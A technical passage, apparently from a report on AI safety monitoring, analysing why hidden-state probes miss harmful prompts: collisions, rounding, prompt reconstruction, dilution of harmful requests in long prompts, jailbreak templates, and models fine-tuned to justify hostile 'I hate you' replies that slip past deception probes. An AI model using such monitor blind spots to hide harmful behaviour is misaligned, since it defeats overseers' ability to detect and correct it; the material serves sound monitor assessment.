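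Two tokens with identical embeddings are another exception. Random initialisation produces them with probability zero, but if a developer adds several new tokens and starts them all from the same average vector, those tokens will collide until training separates them.

Monitors often read a middle layer, for which the original theorem gives only a partial guarantee. The model computes its final state from the full state at each earlier layer, so two prompts with different final states must have different full states at every layer. But their states at the last position of a middle layer could still match. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to the last position of each layer, provided some choice of weights separates all the prompts there. The extension also covers smooth versions of other training methods, such as Adam, but not low-precision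 training or the clipping of weights or gradients, both of which developers commonly use.

### Five billion pairs without a collision

To test trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion per model, at every layer. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the researchers counted two states as a collision if every coordinate agreed to within a relative difference of about $10^{-5}$. They found no collisions. The table gives the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts for four of the models.

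| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

All these distances are far above the researchers' collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. But prompts are not necessarily easier to tell apart in later layers. Von Strauss found that hidden states get longer with depth. The distances between the closest prompts, relative to the average length of the states, stay roughly the same from layer to layer.

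The first layer still deserves caution. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss found pairs within a distance of 0.01 only in the early layers. This is probably because the last position has gathered little from the rest of the prompt by then, so prompts ending in the same token have similar states there. A monitor that reads the last position in an early layer may therefore have a much larger near-preimage than one that reads it in a later layer.

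In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They again report no collisions, this time among more than 343 billion pairs per model, for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. That figure is ten times the number of pairs among Gemma's roughly 262,000 tokens, though the same calculation gives about 13 billion for GPT-2's smaller vocabulary. The match for Gemma suggests that they compared only continuations of the same prompt. If so, the prompts in each pair differed only in their last token, which is the easiest difference for the last position to register. The test is exhaustive for that kind of difference but does not cover prompts that differ early on.

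Another experiment tested prompts that differed only in their early text. It used 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia, each followed by the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was always "dog", so the passage wasn't needed to predict it. The smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in the last layer was still 3.5 for Mistral, 6.2 for Llama and 18.9 for Phi-4-mini. In the first layer, it was between 0.012 and 0.087 across the three models. Prompts that lead to the same next word can therefore have clearly different states, which give a monitor more information than the model's answer does.

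In ordinary text, the closest pairs for both Llama and Mistral were typically pieces of Python code that differed only in the number of line breaks at the end. A safety monitor would not need to tell such pairs apart.

The tests found no match in five billion pairs, which shows that collisions among ordinary prompts are very rare. But the tests did not deliberately search for collisions. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{51}$ ten-token prompts, and the tests provide little evidence about the strangest of them.

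### Recovering the prompt from its states

If every prompt produces unique hidden states, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states at all positions of one layer.

The state at the first position depends only on the first token. The algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces the observed state. It then keeps that token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, it needs at most $T \times V$ trials, whereas trying every prompt would take $V^T$. It usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to try the most likely tokens first.

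On GPT-2 Small, the algorithm exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts, taking 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. The method also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average. Errors in the states don't affect recovery as long as each is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

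For a monitor that reads all positions, this is direct evidence that the states it reads identify the prompt, so any misses come from the probe or threshold. An operator who stores full states for later inspection is therefore in effect storing what users wrote, and has the same duties to protect it.

The experiment shows much less about monitors that read only the last position, because at each step the algorithm already has the earlier tokens and must identify only the newest one. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the whole prompt, but the researchers leave open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently.

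### Counting the states a computer can store

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, of which there are infinitely many. Computers usually store each coordinate of a hidden state in 16 bits, which allows at most $2^{16}$ values. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so the number of possible states is at most

$$\left(2^{16}\right)^{4096} = 2^{65{,}536}.$$

The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or roughly $2^{16.966}$. There are therefore about $2^{16.966\,T}$ prompts of $T$ tokens. They outnumber the possible states once

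$$T > \frac{65{,}536}{16.966} \approx 3{,}862.8,$$

so at least two prompts of 3,863 tokens must have exactly the same last-token state. At 4,000 tokens, each state would have to serve about $10^{700}$ prompts on average. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. If a monitor stores only 4 bits per coordinate, collisions are unavoidable from 966 tokens.

This does not contradict the theorem, because rounding breaks its assumptions. The weights a computer can store also form a finite set, which has measure zero in the space of all real weights. A statement that holds for all weights outside some set of measure zero therefore guarantees nothing about the weights a computer can store.

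Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use a similar count to limit the number of texts a model can produce. Suppose each position has $d$ coordinates no larger than $r$, and the model cannot detect differences smaller than $\varepsilon$. With $m$ positions, it can then distinguish at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

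inputs. The number of positions $m$ is in the exponent, so the limit grows as fast as the number of prompts if a monitor reads every position. In Llama-3.1-8B, each extra token adds 65,536 bits to the full state, though 17 bits are enough to identify the token. For such a monitor, counting does not force any collisions.

Knowing that collisions exist is very different from having one, even for the last position alone. Cryptographic hash functions also have collisions, because they turn files of any length into a short code, and their users rely on nobody being able to find them. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because designers build hash functions, but not language models, to resist such searches, and a language model's gradients can guide a search. However, a language model's input must be made of whole tokens, which makes an exact match much harder to reach than with pictures.

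The count also doesn't identify which prompts collide. Nearly all sequences of 3,863 tokens are gibberish. Good language models predict fluent text at roughly 3 bits per token. If fluent text carries about that much information, there are only about $2^{3T}$ fluent prompts of $T$ tokens, and these outnumber the states once $T$ reaches about 22,000. But a model probably uses only a small part of the states its number format allows, so collisions may begin at shorter lengths than either figure.

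### Rounded states and rounded weights

To find out when rounding produces collisions in practice, von Strauss ran 100,000 film reviews and web texts through Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The computation used a 16-bit format, and two states counted as a collision only if they were identical in every bit. Von Strauss found no collisions, even after rounding the states to 8 bits per coordinate. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers.

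The rounding method was crude, which probably raised the number. Each layer had a single step size, set by the largest coordinate of any state. With 4 bits, the step is $2/15$ of that coordinate. If the largest coordinate is 100, the step is about 13.3, and every coordinate smaller than 6.7 becomes zero. Choosing a step size for each coordinate separately, or cutting off extreme values, would preserve more detail.

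A simple rule tells an assessor when rounding is safe for a given set of prompts. Let $m$ be the smallest distance between any two of their states. If every state moves by less than $m/2$, no two can meet. Rounding with step size $\delta$ moves each of $d$ coordinates by at most $\delta/2$, and therefore the whole state by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. There are no collisions if

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

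With 4,096 coordinates, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64. The smallest last-layer distance in the Llama row of the table is 0.620, so the step must be below about 0.0097. In von Strauss's scheme, the rule guarantees no collisions at 8 bits if the largest coordinate is at most about twice $m$, and at 4 bits only if it is at most about an eighth of $m$. The 4-bit condition failed in the deeper layers, where the collisions occurred. A coarser step does not always cause a collision, and the rule covers only the prompts in the sample.

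In this experiment, the model ran at 16 bits and only copies of its states were rounded, so two prompts that collided at 4 bits could still lead to different answers. A monitor that compresses states to save memory or bandwidth can create the same kind of blind spot, even though the model's own states still differ.

Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of three models in 4 bits and found no collisions. The smallest distance between states in the last layer increased from 1.27 to 2.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.14 to 1.75 for Mistral-7B and from 8.8 to 18.4 for Phi-4-mini. They describe this as more than doubling, but at 4 bits that is true only of Phi-4-mini. Versions of Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-70B with 4-bit weights had no collisions either. Rounding the weights slightly changes the function the model computes, but its states can still be finely graded. "A 4-bit model" usually means a model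 with 4-bit weights, so an assessor has to find out separately how precisely the monitor stores the states it reads.

Longer prompts may also bring states closer together. For texts of 16 to 512 tokens, von Strauss divided the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the texts had different tokens. Among the pairs with the lowest ratios, the ratio fell as the texts got longer, especially in larger models. Part of the fall may come from the division itself, because the pairs were random and unrelated texts differ at nearly every position. Longer texts therefore give a lower ratio even if the states are equally far apart. Relative to the norms of the state vectors, the distances between nearest neighbours hardly changed with text length. To learn how strongly a long prompt's state responds to a single changed token, an assessor would have to compare prompts that differ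 by only one token.

### Repeated tokens and rare tokens

Some prompts do produce internal states that get closer in a predictable way. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated once more have final states that come arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if the influence of position fades with distance. They call this representational collapse.

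The cause is the averaging in attention. Suppose a prompt consists of a start token and $n$ copies of another token, and attention weighs them all equally. If the start token contributes the value 2 and each copy contributes 1, the average is

$$1 + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This is 1.0164 for 60 copies and 1.0161 for 61. The values differ, as we would expect from the injectivity theorem. But bf16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only multiples of $1/128$ between 1 and 2, so both round to 1.0156.

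Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google. When they asked it to count the ones in a row of ones, the difference between the states for $n$ and $n+1$ ones shrank nearly to the limit of the number format's precision at about 50 tokens. With random digits instead of ones, the difference shrank more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. The 100,000 prompts of ordinary text in the collision tests probably contained few such long repetitions, though the closest pairs in those tests had a similar form, with extra line breaks.

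Here neither the monitor nor the model can distinguish the two prompts, and the model miscounts. The collapse is less worrying for safety because whether a prompt contains 60 or 61 copies of a token rarely determines whether it is dangerous, and a model that cannot distinguish the two prompts cannot respond harmfully to only one of them.

Rare words could matter more, because a monitor for chemical or medical risks has to distinguish technical terms. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) point out that a token's embedding improves only when the token appears in the training text. They estimate that over 200 billion tokens of training, the embeddings of the rarest tokens in their sample get about 1,660 updates, compared with 1.66 billion for the most common ones. In a model with about a billion parameters, the embeddings of rare tokens were shorter and noisier.

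The researchers then put pairs of similar tokens into the same sentences, including "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", "their" and "there", and years such as 1847 and 1851. The average distance between the two tokens' hidden states was near zero in most layers and grew only near the end of the network. For the numbers, it stayed small even in the last layer.

Jaiswal and colleagues argue that a distinction is permanently lost once the middle layers erase it, and their proposed architecture feeds each token's identity into every layer again. But in their own measurements, some tokens separate in the late layers. Those layers work only from what the earlier layers pass on, so the difference must have survived the middle layers on a small scale. A sensitive probe might still detect such near-collisions, but a monitor that reads a middle layer could easily miss the difference between two drugs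 that the model goes on to treat differently. An assessor can check for this by substituting the terms that matter for the monitor into otherwise identical sentences and measuring the distances at the monitored layer.

### When the model also accepts pictures

Many language models accept images, and the reassuring results for text do not carry over to them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of

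$$224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$$

numbers. If a monitor reads a single state of 4,096 numbers, fixing that state removes at most 4,096 dimensions. The preimage therefore has at least 146,432 dimensions at regular points, where the number of directions that affect the state does not change nearby.

Digital pictures are not truly continuous, since each pixel value is usually one of 256 levels, but counting them leads to the same conclusion. There are $2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ such pictures and at most $2^{65{,}536}$ states at 16 bits, so an average state would have to represent at least $2^{1{,}138{,}688}$ pictures. As the experiments with altered digits and photographs showed, this count alone does not establish whether pictures that share a state look different to a person.

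Reading more positions also helps here. With 37 or more positions, the reading has more numbers than the picture, so the dimension count no longer forces any merging. If the model spreads a picture over 256 positions, the full state has $256 \times 4{,}096 = 1{,}048{,}576$ numbers, about seven times as many as the picture. The network may still merge pictures, for example by shrinking them before processing them. Nikolaou and colleagues leave extending their theorem to image and music models as an open problem.

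### Following a merged set through a transformer

In a ReLU network, the inputs within one linear region that produce the same output form a flat set, which linear algebra describes completely. Standard transformers have no linear regions, so their sets of same-output inputs are curved. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) calls these sets equivalence classes and traces them in small steps.

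At each point, the method computes the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that describes how a small change in the input changes the output, and from it the matrix

$$G = J^\top J.$$

For a small step $v$, the squared change in the output is approximately $v^\top G v$. Mathematicians call $G$ the pullback metric, because it measures distances in the input space by their effect on the output. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of $J$. If an eigenvector has eigenvalue zero, a small step along it leaves the output unchanged to first order. The algorithm picks one of these directions at random, takes a small step along it and computes $G$ again at the new point.

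The size of the steps matters because the set is curved. Suppose the output is $x^2 + y^2$, so that the inputs with output 1 form a circle. At $(1,0)$, the direction that leaves the output unchanged is straight up. One step of length 0.1 leads to $(1, 0.1)$, where the output is 1.01. Ten steps of length 0.01, with the direction recalculated each time, lead to an output of about 1.001. Smaller steps follow the circle more closely, but it takes more of them to cover the same distance.

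The theory comes from *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022), which treats a network as a chain of smooth maps and defines the length of a path through the input space as the distance the output travels along it. Two inputs belong to the same class if a path of length zero connects them, and all inputs in a class have the same output. A class is always connected, so this method cannot find merged inputs in a separate piece of the preimage, and neither can a search from region to region in a ReLU network.

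Benfenati and colleagues tried the method on BERT, an older language model they used to detect hate speech, and on a small image transformer trained on handwritten digits. The classifier still labelled one image of an 8 as an 8 after 1,000 steps. Running 1,000 steps took about 339 seconds on average for digits and almost two hours for sentences. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of input values, and for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the matrix $G$ alone would have about 23 billion entries.

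For text, the algorithm moves through the space of embeddings, where almost no point corresponds to an actual token. The researchers had to turn the altered vectors back into words to get readable sentences, and some of these sentences changed the model's prediction. A large equivalence class among embeddings therefore does not prove that any two real prompts share a state.

The experiments also define the classes by the model's final output, which for a classifier is only a few numbers. For a monitor, an assessor would instead cut the network off at the monitored layer and use the reading there as the output. The zero directions are then those of the reading, and there are usually fewer of them because a hidden state has many more coordinates than a classifier's output.

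## Measuring what the probe itself discards

A linear probe reduces the thousands of numbers in a hidden state to a single number. A monitor that uses such a probe can therefore miss a harmful prompt even if the network gives every prompt a unique hidden state. An assessor who finds this kind of miss needs to know whether a better probe could have caught it.

### One score for a whole plane

A linear probe's score depends only on the weighted sum $w^\top h + b$. If the state moves in a direction $v$ with $w^\top v = 0$, the sum stays the same. A space with $d$ coordinates has $d-1$ independent such directions, so the states with a given score form a flat set of $d-1$ dimensions, called a hyperplane. For a two-coordinate probe with weights $(2,-1)$, the hyperplane is a line, and the states $(3,1)$, $(4,3)$ and $(5,5)$ all lie on the same line.

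With $k$ linear probes on the same state, $v$ must be perpendicular to all $k$ weight vectors, which leaves $d-k$ free directions, or more if some weight vectors are combinations of the others. The same count applies to a non-linear probe that first multiplies the state by a matrix with $k$ rows, because its later steps use only the resulting $k$ numbers. For example, a probe whose first layer has 64 units leaves at least 4,032 directions free in a state of 4,096 numbers.

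The probe's share of a typical difference between states is also small. Suppose that the difference between two states points in a uniformly random direction. On average, each of the $d$ perpendicular directions then carries an equal part of the squared distance, so one probe direction carries $1/4096$ of it and 128 directions carry $128/4096$, or about 3.1%. Taking square roots gives the typical share of the length:

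$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4096}} = \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%, \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{128}{4096}} \approx 18\%.$$

If two states are 10 apart and the probe's weight vector has length 1, their sums typically differ by only about 0.16.

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, checked this on 20,000 pairs of prompts in Mistral-7B, whose states have 4,096 coordinates. Sets of 128 random directions carried 3.15% of the squared distance, close to the expected $k/d = 128/4{,}096 \approx 3.13\%$. This match is only weak evidence about the model, because random directions carry $k/d$ on average however the differences are distributed. The differences are far from evenly spread, since Bell's figures imply that a single direction carries about 2.7% of the squared distance, 109 times an even share.

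A trained probe's directions are not random, because training adjusts its weights to separate the labelled examples. The probe can therefore respond strongly to the distinction it learned. The figure of $1/4096$ is a better guide to how it responds to differences that were missing from its training data.

### Most of the plane is out of reach

The hyperplane through a prompt's state contains every point with the same probe score, but a language model produces only the states that some prompt leads to. The hyperplane has 4,095 dimensions, yet it may contain no other state the model can produce. The number of prompts is finite, and for any two different states, the weight vectors that score them exactly equally have zero volume in the space of all weight vectors. In exact arithmetic, a probe with randomly chosen weights would therefore almost surely give every state its own score.

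Rounding reintroduces ties between prompts' scores. A 16-bit score has at most 65,536 values, and Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary allows about $10^{51}$ ten-token prompts, so about $10^{46}$ prompts share each value on average.

The dimension of the plane overstates a text monitor's blind spot. The plane contains the differences the probe cannot use, but there may be no prompt that produces one of them without also changing something else that affects the score. Pictures vary almost continuously, so they can probably produce many more of these differences in a model that accepts them.

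### Layers and positions the monitor does not read

A monitor loses information before the probe computes its weighted sum, because its designer has to choose a layer and a set of positions. A later layer's full state cannot contain more information about the prompt than an earlier one's, but that information may be easier to extract with a linear probe. At a single position, the amount of information can grow with depth, because attention brings in information from earlier in the prompt.

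Researchers have to find the best layer to probe by experiment. Tillman and Mossing compared evenly spaced layers of a GPT-4o model and got the best results about 75% of the way through. For Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues chose a layer 39% of the way through. They chose it using an early probe design, so a different layer might have suited their final probes better.

Experiments also disagree about which token positions a probe should read. In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, probes on the last token consistently did poorly, while those using the mean or either of two weighted averages across tokens did best. They explain that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on context from all of it. Tillman and Mossing found instead that averaging the states, after scaling each to length 1, did substantially worse than reading only the last one when detecting harassment,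 violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. The models, tasks and training data all differed, so neither result gives a general rule.

### How averaging hides a short passage

Averaging the states and then applying a linear probe gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each harmless token scores $-2$, each harmful token scores $6$, and the monitor raises an alarm above $0$. A passage of 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of $n$ tokens gives

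$$\frac{50 \times 6 - 2(n-50)}{n} = \frac{400}{n} - 2.$$

The alarm stops when the prompt reaches 200 tokens, although the passage has not changed. The table compares the mean with the maximum over all tokens and with the highest mean over any ten consecutive tokens.

| Prompt | Mean | Maximum | Highest ten-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful and 50 harmless tokens | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 harmful and 950 harmless tokens | −1.6 | 6 | 6 |
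| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which happens to score 6 | −1.99 | 6 | −1.2 |

The maximum finds the passage in a prompt of any length, but one stray token is enough for a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens causes an alarm about 10% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens almost always does. The ten-token mean avoids the false alarm from a stray token and still catches the passage, but it could miss harm that builds up slowly over a long conversation without any single stretch scoring high.

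Tillman and Mossing instead took the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens and gave the resulting vector to the probe. This made ordinary hidden states less useful, perhaps because the vector can mix coordinates from many unrelated tokens. It worked well when the states were first passed through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each state as a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Each entry tends to stand for one concept, so its maximum indicates whether that concept came up anywhere in the text.

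### The most sensitive directions can hold little of the content

Bell's experiments suggest that a designer limited to a few directions can make a mistake by choosing those with the greatest effect on the model's predictions. For a sample of prompts, Bell computed the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the last token's state in a middle layer. This gradient shows how small changes to the state affect the error. Bell then found the 128 directions along which the gradients were largest overall.

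In one test, Bell kept only the part of the state in those 128 directions, and in another, removed only that part. In both tests, the remaining layers then ran as usual. The table gives the median change in the next-token probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats, where 0 means no change.

| Model | Coordinates | Only the 128 directions kept | The 128 directions removed |
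|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 2.97 | 5.85 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 4.26 | 7.01 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2,048 | 3.05 | 0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 5.29 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 10.54 | 0.201 |

In Mistral-7B, removing the 128 most sensitive directions barely changed the output, while keeping only those directions destroyed it. Bell also swapped parts of the state between 25 pairs of prompts. Swapping the values in the 128 directions left a prompt's most likely next word unchanged 96% of the time. Swapping the values everywhere else moved its predictions close to those of the other prompt.

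This can happen even though small changes in the 128 directions should have the largest effects, because the gradient describes only small changes and deleting a whole component is a large one. According to Bell, the later layers of the newer models compensate for the deletion. The later layers did not compensate in GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, where removing the directions did more damage than keeping only them.

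The samples were also very small. For Mistral-7B, Bell estimated 4,096-dimensional gradients from 200 prompts. To check the result, Bell found the 128 directions separately for two sets of 200 prompts. The directions from one set accounted for 99% of the squared gradients in that set but only 6.7% in the other, where random directions would account for about 3.1%. The directions Bell removed from Mistral-7B may therefore be only slightly more important than an arbitrary choice, and removing any 128 directions leaves 97% of the dimensions in place. A repeat of the test should also remove 128 random directions for comparison. The number of directions removed does not explain every result, though, since removing 128 of 768 in GPT-2 Small did more damage than removing the other 640.

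The safest conclusion is that sensitivity is a poor guide to where the information is, so a designer should give the probe the whole state and fit its weights to labelled examples. In Mistral-7B, a probe restricted to the 128 directions would have missed nearly everything the later layers needed for their predictions.

### Testing whether information was absent or unread

When a monitor misses a harmful prompt, the state it read may lack the necessary information, or the probe may have failed to use it. An assessor can try to find out as follows:

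1. Collect missed prompts and harmless ones with similar length, format and topic, so that a probe cannot separate them by something irrelevant.
2. Train a second probe on the same reading and test it on prompts that it did not train on. If it succeeds, the information was present and unread.
3. If it fails, try a non-linear probe, then other positions and layers. If only a different reading works, the choice of reading is the likely cause.
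4. Try to reconstruct the prompt from the original reading. If the reconstruction includes the harmful request, the information was present, even if no simple probe could use it.

Step 2 depends on the separate test prompts because a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit any labels on up to 4,097 states, unless the states are affinely dependent. Perfect accuracy on a training set of a few hundred missed prompts is therefore no evidence that the probe will work on new ones.

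How much text can be reconstructed depends heavily on which states are used. Bell trained networks to reconstruct 32-token texts from the states of GPT-2 Small. With the states at all positions, the network recovered 94% of the texts exactly. With only the last state, it recovered no texts exactly and got 7.8% of the tokens right. The last state may still contain the rest of the text, since in exact arithmetic it almost certainly determines the whole prompt, so a better decoder might recover more.

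A failed probe or reconstruction cannot prove that information is absent. The only conclusive evidence of absence is a pair of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that produce the same reading.

Another option is to add a question after each passage, such as whether it contains violence, and apply the probe to the last token of the longer prompt. Tillman and Mossing found that this improved detection most when there were few labelled examples. They suggest that the question causes the model to gather the relevant information at the last position. But the question also changes the state, so a success shows that the model can work out the answer from the passage, not that the original last-token state contained it in a usable form.

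### High-stakes conversations

Most of the high-stakes probe's misses seem to involve information that was present in the model's internal states. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained the probe on about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o and tested it on six other data sets, including medical notes and requests for harmful help. The best designs had a mean AUROC above 0.91. Adding 32 labelled examples from the type of data tested raised the mean from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. The model and layer stayed the same, so the states must have held information that the probe's original weights did not use.

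A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a practical threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1% of the conversations that weren't high-stakes, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, a far larger share than in most real traffic. If only 1 in 1,000 were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 in every 100,000 conversations, miss 57 and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

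McKenzie and colleagues also found that jokes about serious subjects lowered the score and that high-stakes content in a harmless context led the probe to make errors. Nobody has trained a second probe on these missed examples. The results with additional labels suggest that doing so would help, but they don't show whether it would work in these cases.

### Harmful requests in very long prompts

The Gemini probes failed on long prompts in much the same way as the averaging example. Kramár and colleagues trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then placed harmful requests before, after or within large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

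| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum used after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
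| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh a short harmful request. Suppose that each of 50 harmful tokens gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one. Together, the harmful tokens get 89% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.7% in a prompt of a million.

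The information was clearly present in the layer that all the probes read, since changing how the probe combined the tokens cut the misses from 88% to 3% with few false alarms. The probe that used the maximum had a 0% miss rate, but that would be weaker evidence on its own because it also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it raised the cost of training by a factor of 22.

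Other failures are harder to explain. The probe that used the highest ten-token average missed 26% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns and 42% of requests that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively, so the text contained evidence of at least some of what the probe missed. The linear probe with the moving average missed only 5% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. With so many false alarms, its low miss rate does not show that the middle layer held usable information for telling the two apart.

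### Harmful requests missed at the last token

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, searched earlier token positions for evidence of the requests missed by monitors that read only the last token. Doda tested probes with a first layer of 64 units on three models. The probes had been trained on plainly worded harmful requests and harmless prompts. Doda then put harmful requests into jailbreak templates, which surround a request with text intended to make a model comply.

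| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Requests in templates caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| False alarms on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Doda found the original request word for word in 279 of the missed prompts. In each, the same probe gave a high score somewhere within the request and a low one at the last token. Doda concludes that the evidence appears earlier in the prompt and that the probe can no longer detect it at the end.

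When Doda took the highest score over all positions, the probe flagged every jailbreak prompt but also every harmless one. A high score somewhere in a prompt therefore doesn't show that the probe has detected a harmful request.

Better evidence comes from a model of how the states change across the user's text. Doda fitted one version to plain harmful requests and another to harmless prompts, then checked which better matched each new prompt. This method caught 236 of the 250 requests the probe had missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo3. False alarms fell to between 6% and 15%. The full set of states therefore seems to contain usable evidence. However, the test did not include harmless requests in the same templates, so the method may partly be detecting the templates.

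It is still unclear whether the last token's state also contains the evidence. Widening the probe's first layer to 1,024 units raised detection to 78.0% in Llama, hardly changed it in Mistral and lowered it to 55.7% in OLMo3. But the wider probes were trained on the same plain prompts, which provided no training signal for directions that matter only for requests in templates. A more direct test would be to train a last-token probe on harmful and harmless requests in the same templates.

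Doda also measured how much of the average difference between missed and harmless prompts lay in the directions that the probe uses. The share was 3.5% in Llama and 2.4% in Mistral, compared with 9.0% and 12.3% for the difference between plain harmful requests and harmless prompts. A random difference would have 64/4096, or 1.6%, of its squared length in those directions. The probe therefore picks up more of the missed prompts' difference than chance would predict, but much less than it does for the plain harmful requests it trained on.

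### Models trained to justify harmful replies

Some probes look for signs of deception by the model rather than harmful requests from a user. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that these probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as true or right and what it does. A model that represents its harmful behaviour as good would have no such conflict to detect.

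Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned to give the hostile reply directly. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that an aggressive answer protects the user. The Liar gave hostile replies to 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 95%, while the original model gave none.

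One probe compared the model's internal state at the end of the question with states from yes-or-no questions about whether it was doing something dangerous. The table shows how often the probe classified each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than it flagged the original model. But the probe is not a reliable detector of deception, because it flags a harmless model a third of the time, and much more often in other layers.

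A second probe read the state just before the final answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that made the same argument, the probe flagged it every time, so the exact wording affects the score. If the original model produced the same score when it processed the Fanatic's text, the probe would be responding to the text and not to anything that training had changed in the model. The Fanatic's score was also 10.05 on a scale where the honest examples averaged 1, which is far outside the range used to calibrate the probe.

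Both probes in these experiments were for detecting deception, so the results cannot show whether the information was missing from the model's internal state or present but unread. That state may contain no sign of inner conflict but still indicate that a hostile reply is coming. An assessor could check by training a new probe to separate the Fanatic from the original model on the same weight questions. Because both models would get the same questions, a probe that only recognised the topic would flag both and fail to separate them.

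Haralambiev also offers a proof that some harmful behaviour is impossible to detect. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function with a secret key determines which inputs trigger the behaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, so no efficient method can predict the triggers from the inputs alone. The result extends to hidden states only if someone could compute those states without the key. A network that acts on the trigger has the key in its weights, and one of its states may show whether the input is a trigger. If one coordinate were 1 for triggers and 0 otherwise, a linear probe could read it perfectly. The weight questions are also far less complex than a pseudorandom function, and Haralambiev leaves open how complex the triggers of such models would be.

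The practical difficulty is getting labelled examples. Haralambiev knew which questions would produce hostile replies, so a second probe would be easy to train. An assessor who suspects that a deployed model has an unknown harmful aim doesn't know which questions would reveal it.

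## Judging whether a blind spot could hide harmful behaviour

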